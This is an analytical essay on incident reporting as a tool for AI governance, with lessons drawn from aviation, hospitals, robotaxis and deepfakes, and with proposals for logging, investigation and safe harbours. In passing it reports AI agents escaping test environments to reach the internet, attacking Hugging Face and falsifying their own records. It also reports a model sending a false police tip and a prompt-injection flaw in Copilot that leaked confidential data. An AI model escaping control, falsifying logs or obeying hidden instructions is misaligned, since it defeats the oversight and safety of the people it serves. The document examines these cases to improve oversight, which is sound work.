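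The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and the airline pilots' union argued that it should not also receive the reports. NASA took over that role in April 1976. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone.

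NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system works. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others send reports voluntarily. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter with questions before removing all identifying details and destroying the original. If a report describes a hazard, they alert whoever has the authority to fix it.

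A federal rule quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
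- the person reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Over the last ten years of that period, the ratio was closer to one in 600. Analysts may have been finding fewer new hazards, or more people may have been reporting the same ones. Reports also fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the number of reports depends heavily on how much flying there is.

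Some alerts clearly lead to changes. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts had conflicting information about a holding pattern and arranged a correction. NASA lists both as successes in its briefing but does not report whether pilots made fewer mistakes afterwards.

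Incident reports can also accumulate without leading to any change. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day. The board's chair said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal.

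An official told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed these events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. She also said staff feared retaliation and managers often discouraged reports because reporting made their facility look bad. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time.

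Flying has nevertheless become much safer since the 1970s, and McGregor credits this partly to record-keeping, though it is hard to say how much record-keeping contributed. The TWA crash also helped persuade the FAA to require airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground. That requirement and NASA's system took effect within months of each other, so either could have caused a later fall in crashes into mountains. Better engines, flight simulators and collision warnings followed.

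Comparing countries might help, since Britain started a similar system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. But airlines in all these countries fly the same aircraft and learn from each other's accidents, so a country without its own system still benefits from everyone else's.

### Drugs, devices and hospitals

American drug companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. Makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. Hospitals must also report device problems. Analysts then look for problems that people report unusually often with one product. A cluster of reports is a reason to suspect the product, but it does not show how common the problem is. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat such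 reports as a complement to randomised trials and large studies.

Both kinds of evidence contributed to the withdrawal of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. By July 1999, the American vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Officials recommended suspending the vaccine, further studies supported the link, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. The withdrawal ended the harm caused by the vaccine, but American infants then had no rotavirus vaccine until 2006, so the withdrawal's overall effect on their health is less clear.

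Hospitals also run internal reporting systems, partly modelled on aviation's. English hospitals and other health services reported 612,414 incidents in the six months to March 2012. One estimate put the staff time spent filling in Britain's reports at the equivalent of 1,184 full-time workers.

*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared incident reports with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patients' records, and gave no firm evidence that reports worked better. The other 35 examined what the reports led to. Many described new procedures or training, but few showed that patients were safer, and they gave little evidence of the deeper change that Argyris and Schön called double-loop learning.

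Even the encouraging results are hard to interpret. One study reported that medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year after a second person began checking each dispensed medicine, but the figures would have looked the same if staff had just reported fewer errors. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, 25 of 29 improvements prompted by staff reports were still in place when researchers published their results, but the hospital had introduced other safety projects at the same time. Stavropoulou and colleagues also selected studies for relevance without screening them for quality, and hospitals have more reason to publish successes than failures. The true effect may be smaller than the published studies suggest.

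The inspector general of the US health department traced individual harms through hospitals' systems. Reviewers had identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and the inspector general later asked the hospitals what they had done about them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the results:

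| Stage | Harm events |
|---|---|
| Covered by the hospitals' answers | 266 |
| Known to have entered a hospital's reporting or surveillance system | 94 |
| Of those, with enough information to trace the response | 48 |
| Investigated | 17 |
| Followed by an improvement | 11 |

Hospitals are known to have made improvements, such as training staff, after about 4 per cent of the 266 events. This figure counts improvements whether or not they worked. If hospitals responded as often to the 46 captured events that could not be traced as to the other captured events, the figure would be about 8 per cent. The law required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside authorities, but they reported five.

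Hospitals have become better at noticing harm. They missed 86 per cent of harm events in the HHS inspector general's 2012 report and 49 per cent in the 2025 report, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Yet the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who were harmed barely fell, from 27 per cent in October 2008 to about 25 per cent in October 2018, according to the inspector general's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. The comparison is rough, because patients and treatments changed over the decade and the 2025 report also counted surveillance systems that don't depend on staff reports. Still, these figures give little reason to think that recording more harm is enough to reduce it.

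Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, explain why so many incident reports lead to no change. A hospital typically receives thousands a year, many of them about similar, low-risk problems. In earlier studies, only 32 to 65 per cent of reports contained useful information about causes. Hospitals have concentrated on collecting and classifying reports and rarely tell nurses what happened next. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) cites a study in which only 3 per cent of processed reports included written recommendations for preventing a repeat. Staff notice this lack of follow-up, and *Analysis of health care professionals’ incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* (2023) lists a feeling that nothing will improve among the main reasons health workers, particularly doctors, do not report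 incidents.

The HHS inspector general's report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* recommended that hospital inspectors prioritize an existing safety requirement. The inspector general closed that recommendation in November 2025 as "unimplemented".

### Robotaxis and the Cruise crash

Since June 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes. Its order covers automated driving systems, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under human supervision, if either was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and since June 2025 they have had five. The reports do not include miles driven, so they are not enough on their own to compare the safety of different companies' cars.

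Another weakness is that companies can leave important facts out of incident reports, as Cruise did after a crash in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless cars nationwide. It also recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one. That December its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

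The crash led to large changes, but Cruise did so little driverless driving afterwards that nobody can tell whether the new software would have prevented another dragging. Its reported collisions fell because its cars were off the road. Whether the streets became safer depends on who drove its passengers instead.

Austin's school district could check Waymo's software fix more directly because its buses carry cameras, which record violations whether or not Waymo reports them. In November 2025 the district complained that Waymo's robotaxis had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of these incidents came after Waymo said it had updated its software to solve the problem, so the district knew that the first fix had not been enough. Waymo announced a recall the next month.

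### Seventeen events and a contrast with deepfakes

In a rare statistical test, Abraham and colleagues examined whether responses to AI incidents reduce later ones. They chose 17 events that affected self-driving cars: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches or similar milestones. For each one, they compared the incidents recorded by the AI Incident Database (AIID) in the six months before and after. They expected eight of the events to reduce risk and nine to increase it.

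| Expected effect | Incidents fell | Little change | Incidents rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk (8 events) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Higher risk (9 events) | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Only six of the 17 went as expected, and none of the changes was large enough to distinguish from chance. Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies respond so quickly that the effects of the danger and the response cancel out. For example, Uber suspended testing within nine days after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018.

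That may be true, but this method could not show it. The Uber crash and the suspension happened in the same month, so they have the same before-and-after periods and the same result, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. The table lists that fall twice, once as a surprise and once as a success. Incidents appear to have risen sharply after voluntary federal guidance in September 2017, but the six months after the guidance run up to the Uber crash.

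The incident counts are also too small to tell reliably whether a measure worked. The AIID recorded an average of 0.62 self-driving incidents a month, or about four in six months. A measure that halved the risk would leave about two, a difference that often arises by chance. The null result is equally compatible with measures that worked well and measures that did nothing, although Abraham and colleagues call it informative. A quiet period after a crash doesn't show that anyone's response worked either, because in Abraham and colleagues' forecasting model, a spike in one month had almost disappeared by the next.

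Abraham and colleagues found a different pattern in 296 deepfake incidents. Their adjusted estimate of risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. A statistically significant fall followed the video platform TikTok's August 2020 policy, but no improvement or a rise followed later government measures, including the EU AI Act. They attribute the different pattern to who controls the technology. Uber could ground its fleet and TikTok could remove videos, but nobody can recall software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times.

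The explanation is sensible, but the statistics add little to it. Before commercial tools spread, the AIID recorded only about one deepfake incident every five months, so the fall after TikTok's policy may reflect the adjustments more than any change in harm. The AI Act's labelling rules for deepfakes had not begun to apply when the data ended in September 2025, so the Act could hardly have had an effect yet. Some deepfakes also come from an identifiable source. For example, xAI runs Grok and could switch off its image editing for everyone, which the developer of a freely downloadable tool cannot do.

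### Which conditions carry over to AI?

Incident reporting works best for products that stay the same. A drug keeps its formula for decades, so analysts can compare harm in the years before and after a new warning. AI developers replace their models every few months, so if harm falls after a fix, the cause may be the next model rather than the fix. Developers can rerun the conversations that led to an incident on each new version, which would show whether a known fault had returned but not how often users encounter it.

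A company that hosts its own AI system, such as a chatbot or robotaxi service, can update every copy within days, while an airline may need years to refit its fleet. The company loses this advantage once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers.

Exposure data could also be used for chatbots, because companies know how many conversations take place, but they seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate rates. Conversations also vary in risk more than miles do. A question about a film carries almost none of the risk of a question about an overdose, so a useful denominator would count only conversations of a particular kind.

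Reliable reporters are harder to find for AI incidents than for errors in aviation or medicine. Pilots and nurses are trained to recognise errors, often see them happen, and regard reporting as part of their job. A chatbot's user may never learn that an answer was wrong, and has no licence that a regulator could offer to protect in exchange for a report. The staff who run AI tests are more like pilots, and those at OpenAI noticed the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

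But AI products rarely injure their own developers, whereas a pilot who ignores a hazard may die in the crash. Bommasani and colleagues say that reporting works well for risks that regulators and industry both want to reduce. Reporting will probably work better for AI agents that damage their own developer's systems than for chatbots that keep customers talking too long.

### A study that could measure the effect

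Seferian and colleagues have designed a trial that could serve as a model. It tests the SAFE Loop, in which a hospital unit picks one kind of medication error. The unit's nurses learn to write more useful reports, then focus on reporting that error for a set period. Investigators look for the causes, and the nurses hear what they found and what will change. After testing the idea on three units, the team randomly assigned 20 others to the SAFE Loop or usual practice. Random assignment matters because units that volunteer for a safety project may already be safer. The trial was still running in June 2025.

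An AI trial could involve 60 pharmacy chains whose medical chatbots use the same model. Researchers would randomly choose the month when each chain starts investigating every serious report and acting on the findings, until all 60 had started. Each month, they would compare the chains that had started with those still waiting. All the chains would collect reports in the same way throughout the trial, so any difference between them would come from acting on the reports. A new version of the model would reach every chain together, so it would not distort comparisons within the same month. Warnings of immediate danger would have to go to every chain at once, so the trial would measure only the value of more routine learning.

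The researchers could not measure success by the number of reports, because staff might report more once they saw that someone acted on them. A chain that was becoming safer would then look more dangerous. Instead, pharmacists who did not know which chains had started could check a sample of conversations for missed warnings.

The pharmacists could read far fewer conversations if they chose those most likely to contain a missed warning. Suppose the chatbots miss a warning in 40 of every 100,000 conversations about medicines, and the new process halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, the pharmacists would need to read almost 120,000 conversations from chains that had started using the process and as many from chains that had not. If they read only conversations in which a customer mentions a drug with dangerous interactions, and 2 per cent of those contain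 a missed warning, about 2,400 from each group would be enough. The real numbers would be higher, because conversations within one chain tend to resemble each other.

Counting missed warnings would not measure injuries, because many customers will ignore the advice or come to no harm. With customers' consent, the researchers could also check hospital records for bleeding and other reactions. These reactions are much rarer than missed warnings, so 60 chains might be too few to show a difference. In that case the trial could show that acting on reports makes chatbots' advice safer, but not how many hospital admissions it prevents.

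## What institutions and incentives does a working loop need?

The pharmacy chains in such a trial would report to researchers who could not fine or sue them, but most companies report to people who can, and that affects how much they admit. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They identified seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make, including the system's purpose, which affects the other six.

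Wei and Heim consider systems with two purposes, learning how to prevent a repeat and making a company answer for harm it has already caused. The European Commission says its reporting rules serve a third purpose, early warning. The last column of the table extends Wei and Heim's framework to early warning and is not one of their findings.

| Choice | Learning | Accountability | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
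| Who reports, and to whom | Staff and companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies, victims and the public, to a regulator | Anyone who notices, to whoever can stop the danger |
| Type of incident (safety, rights or security) | Separate types, if they need different experts | Whatever the law covers | All types, sorted on arrival |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mostly serious harm | Hazards and near misses |
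| Voluntary or mandatory | Mostly voluntary | Mandatory, with penalties for silence | Mandatory for a short list of dangers |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential or anonymous | Companies named, individuals protected | Known to the recipient, who may need to call back |
| What happens next | Analysis and shared lessons | An audit, a penalty or an order to fix the fault | An immediate alert to others at risk |

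The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May 2026 shows how these purposes conflict. Learning from it requires that the staff who saw it can describe it without fear of punishment. Early warning requires that someone has their names and phone numbers within the hour. To establish accountability, a regulator would ask who had approved the test, and that question is the most likely to deter the staff from talking.

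It also matters which events a reporting system includes. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A system limited to serious harm would have excluded nearly all of that evidence.

Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, and suggest running a separate system for each. American aviation does this by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect their confidential reports. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Participation may also be low in AI, because developers compete hard and guard their technical details, and the industry has almost no trade unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

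### Why one channel is not enough

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called for three kinds of reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). Companies would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and organisations could voluntarily report others under official guidelines. The public, journalists and watchdogs would have a simple way to report what they had seen.

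Each kind of reporting has weaknesses on its own. Mandatory reports cover only the events that legislators thought to list. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced records that analysts could not compare. Members of the public notice harms that companies miss, but they cannot see the companies' logs. CSET therefore wants one authority to set minimum requirements that apply to every report and that agencies in fields such as health and transport could adapt.

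Extra channels can add both reports and details, as they do for collisions between aircraft and birds or other animals. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the Federal Aviation Administration's systems captured 91 per cent of these collisions. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that someone else had also sent.

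Multiple reporting channels can also duplicate each other. In the United States, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them overlapping. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center offers a simpler model for the person reporting, because it takes reports on both pollution and railway accidents, among other matters, and forwards each one to the right agency.

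For AI products, companies also have to pass reports to each other. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent. The pharmacy customer's daughter, like most people, told the business that served her, so a reporting duty would have to cover the pharmacy as well as the model's developer.

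Some AI systems have no developer monitoring them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe how University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. This worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs of the attack, so the first reports would probably come from victims and security researchers. Matias and Zhang therefore want a reporting system that does not depend on the largest developers.

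### What investigators would need

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara examined the gaps that the Hugging Face attack had exposed, in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research organisation. Kara notes that California's officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The EU received a report, but its rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. Kara makes seven recommendations, and the events and rules of 2026 provide an example of the problem behind each:

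| Recommendation | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | No law clearly required OpenAI to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in May |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The AI Act's research exemption may cover models that a company never sells |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the company had investigated the attack |
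| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's disclosure that the agents were its own |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Many of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied were missing small parts |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies that volunteer information can face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet |
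| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI tested its own fixes |

Which records developers should keep depends on what investigators will need to find out. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. Developers may have built the system badly, for example by training it on poor data. Something in the agent's circumstances may have caused the failure, such as hidden instructions on a web page. Or the agent may have made an error in noticing, interpreting, deciding or acting.

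Investigators need three kinds of evidence to tell these causes apart. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning. System documentation identifies the exact version and recent changes. Tool records show what a browser or a payment account allowed the agent to do, and the tool's state before and after. Since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records, developers should also keep a copy that agents cannot alter.

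Ezell and colleagues use a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, to show what happens without this evidence. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public notices did not explain why Copilot had followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request, or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. These failures may need different fixes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft made the right one.

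Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in the incident report and having the company keep the full set for investigators. The company may no longer have those logs when investigators ask for them. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers an agreement to store nothing.

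Anthropic took about two months to detect the false homicide tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police during a company test. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, the logs might have been deleted before anyone looked. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases through someone's account. That would also mean storing some of people's most sensitive conversations for longer.

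A victim also has to know which company to ask for the logs. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want agents to give an identifier that shows which developer is accountable. This would help in a case like the visa applications, where the model was not trying to hide. An agent evading its controls might remove the identifier, so developers would also need their own record of every outside system their agents contacted.

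Officials then need the power and expertise to use what companies have kept. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that American state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. That summary would not explain how hard the test environment was to escape, what pressure the task put on the agents, or whether staff had seen earlier signs. OpenAI later answered many of these questions voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to demand answers, and they would let a company send a brief notice first if a full report would delay its response to the incident.

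In Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and Ho argue that governments can start a reporting system small and expand it with help from outside partners, so it does not necessarily need a new agency or a huge budget.

CSET wants an independent agency to investigate the causes of major AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American air crashes. The board cannot issue rules or fines, and companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the accident. Because the board is separate from the regulator, it can also criticise it, as it did after the 2025 collision near Washington. Stein and colleagues cite research linking transport safety boards to sharp falls in deaths, though only in high-income countries.

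Developers already have a private channel for sharing lessons. In March 2025 six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to tell each other about flaws in AI models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous new abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the scheme, credits it with making members' products safer in an issue brief (2026) but gives no examples. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear.

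Events in the summer of 2026 tested this channel. Anthropic belonged to the scheme, yet it says it found evidence of its own models' break-ins after OpenAI's public disclosure. OpenAI may also have sent a private warning, but only the public disclosure could reach developers outside the scheme.

Someone also has to check the fix. A regulator could keep each case open until people who did not design the fix have tested it.

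### Which reports should officials read first?

A regulator that accepted near misses could receive far more reports than its staff could investigate. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated four ways of choosing between them. In a typical month, their imaginary authority receives 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. Each report has a processing cost, a potential damage score and an accessibility score from 0 to 1, which reflects how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The simulation combines the last two:

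priority = log(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

The logarithm keeps a few very large scores from dominating the ranking. The authority spends three months measuring its workload and can then process about half of it. Cebrian and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each policy. The last column divides the average damage by the average cost.

| Policy | Average potential damage per processed report | Average cost per processed report | Damage addressed per unit of cost |
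|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random choice | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| High priority, spread across types of risk | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Choosing reports by priority addressed more than twice as much potential damage as taking them in order, for the same money. Spreading attention across different types of risk reduced that amount by only about 5 per cent. A few extreme reports strongly influence these averages, so the small differences between policies may be due to chance.

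Cebrian and colleagues then added two reactions. People became more motivated to report if the authority handled more of their group's reports than they expected, and less motivated if it handled fewer. Each report the authority handled also made that type of problem rarer, while neglected problems gradually returned. When the authority concentrated on high-priority reports, experts became more motivated to report, while users and public testers became less motivated. Security problems became rarer, but content moderation failures returned.

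If real users behaved this way, those who never heard back would stop sending complaints. Complaints about a neglected problem could then fall while the problem grew, and the authority could badly misread its own figures.

Much of this result follows from the assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues gave experts' reports a damage scale five times that of users' reports, and assumed that only users would report failures of content moderation. A policy that favours experts was therefore bound to neglect those failures. The team also applied its ranking to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations with toxic content, using toxicity ratings from software in place of damage. The test shows that the ranking can sort a large collection, but not whether ignored users stop reporting. There is better evidence for that effect in the health workers who do not report incidents because they expect nothing to improve.

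The pharmacy customer's complaint would probably rank low, because nobody could tell from one bad answer that a software change had affected every long conversation. An authority could reduce the risk of missing such problems by spending perhaps a tenth of its time on randomly chosen reports, which would give it a rough idea of what the unread reports contain. It could also tell people what happened to their reports.

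### Who may use a candid report?

A report that explains exactly what a company did wrong helps other engineers, but it also helps anyone suing the company. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. Companies worried about litigation may also keep fewer records. But secrecy has also kept the public from learning about dangers, as when manufacturers used court orders and confidential settlements to hide product defects.

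A safe harbour reduces the risk of reporting by limiting the penalties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one in which a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, promptly discloses it and corrects it can receive a lower penalty or immunity. Serious or bad-faith cases can be excluded. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a kind of bond in advance and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith, so they would lose money if they failed to report.

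Developers argue that they need protection to share information openly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that its members will hold back if joining a private discussion can expose them to a penalty or legally require them to file a report.

How a safe harbour affects victims depends on which consequences it removes. If a regulator waived the pharmacy's fine, the customer would lose nothing. If the safe harbour blocked lawsuits, she might have to pay for her hospital stay herself. If it only kept the company's report out of court, she could still sue but might struggle to prove that engineers had shortened the chatbot's memory.

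One compromise is to protect a company's analysis of its mistakes while leaving the underlying logs available to courts. American law has a similar rule for air crashes. Lawyers cannot use the safety board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered.

The Trump administration supports legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to cause conflicts over who pays. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website, the president's AI task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. These policies could coexist, because relief from regulators' penalties would not stop a victim from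 suing.

Confidentiality lets a company report an incident without the public learning its name or secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation rules that require people to report certain events, but also require identifying details to be removed and protect reporters from punishment for honest mistakes. It suggests that a similar approach could support reporting under Article 73 of the AI Act. It also proposes giving different levels of detail to the public, to researchers reproducing an incident and to courts.

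Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because so few companies build the most advanced models that a description of the incident could identify the one responsible. Complete secrecy would leave victims unaware that AI had contributed to their injury. Stein and colleagues warn that where governments have promised full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety.

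Public disclosure is the most useful option for researchers, and it lets users protect themselves. Arnold and Llerena point out that academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies publicly asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack. Some details could help attackers, so a company may need to fix a flaw before describing it. Companies also get little reward for honesty under public disclosure, because publishing a full account invites more criticism than saying nothing.

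Researchers also need legal protection, because a company could sue someone who tests its product without permission. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes safe harbours for outsiders who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. This protection is easier to reconcile with victims' interests because it shields the person who found the flaw rather than the company that caused it.

### Would more reporting produce useful information?

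Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that broad reporting requirements would burden companies and could produce little useful information. He also thinks reporting could lead to lawsuits. He would concentrate on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

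Hospitals' experience supports the first objection, since they receive thousands of reports and act on few of them. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses, while Kara wants to make reporting them mandatory. Whether a mandatory rule would work depends largely on how it defines a near miss. A duty to report anything that might have caused harm would be hard to apply, but a duty to report any agent that reached the internet without permission would be fairly clear, and it would have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May.

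Narrow definitions also have risks. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. The same research found that mandatory reports to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies became more careful. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, but these results suggest that reporting can reduce harm even if nobody learns anything from the reports.

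If researchers are right that agents escaped hundreds or thousands of times in the summer of 2026, even a narrow reporting rule would produce many reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest adjusting how much must be reported to suit the event. A law could require short notices about a wide range of events and demanding reports about only a few.

The Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, disagrees with Thierer about lawsuits. Its director of US AI governance told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed system would reduce companies' legal risk. A company being sued has to show that it acted reasonably, and one that had studied other companies' incidents and improved its product would have documents to prove it.

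That argument works for companies that act on what they learn. A record that the pharmacy had read about a similar failure elsewhere would help its defence if it had then retested its chatbot, but would help the customer's lawyer if it had done nothing. Companies that expect to ignore warnings therefore have a reason to avoid receiving them, so a voluntary system would probably miss those companies.

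## Which risks cannot be managed by waiting for harm?

Even if every company joined a reporting system, it would reveal most dangers only after they had hurt someone or nearly done so. That can be acceptable if the harm is limited, somebody notices it, and people can still change the technology afterwards. Some AI risks do not meet all three conditions.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can prevent a technology's harms only if they foresee them while they can still change the technology, and they rarely do. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive.

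Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could predict the later problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. By the time those problems were obvious, changing the car meant also changing the many other technologies that depended on it.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. An AI company follows this advice if it first offers a new model to a small group of users on its own servers. Collingridge also recommended keeping several technical options open, which Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, consider a neglected part of his work.

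Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. The same objection applies to waiting for evidence, which relies on a forecast that society can recover from the first serious harm.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a certain kind of AI disaster has a 2 per cent chance of occurring in any given year. The chance of five years without one is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90 per cent. An official should therefore expect five years without a disaster even though the risk is real.

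| Assumed yearly probability | Chance of five years without the event |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 90% |
| 10% | 59% |

Five years without harm are some evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but they hardly help to distinguish 2 per cent from 0.1 per cent. Someone who first thought those two figures equally likely would still give the higher one a 48 per cent chance. It would take almost 150 years without harm to make a 2 per cent risk look implausible by the usual statistical standard.

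The AI record is even weaker evidence. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but models were less capable in the years without an event than they are now. It also assumes that somebody would notice and record the event, which is likely for a disaster but not for a slow harm. A risk that appears in researchers' lists but not in incident databases may therefore be small, or it may be rare, new or hard to see.

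*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the space shuttle *Challenger* to illustrate the danger of relying on a clean record. The shuttle had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

### Harms too large to learn from

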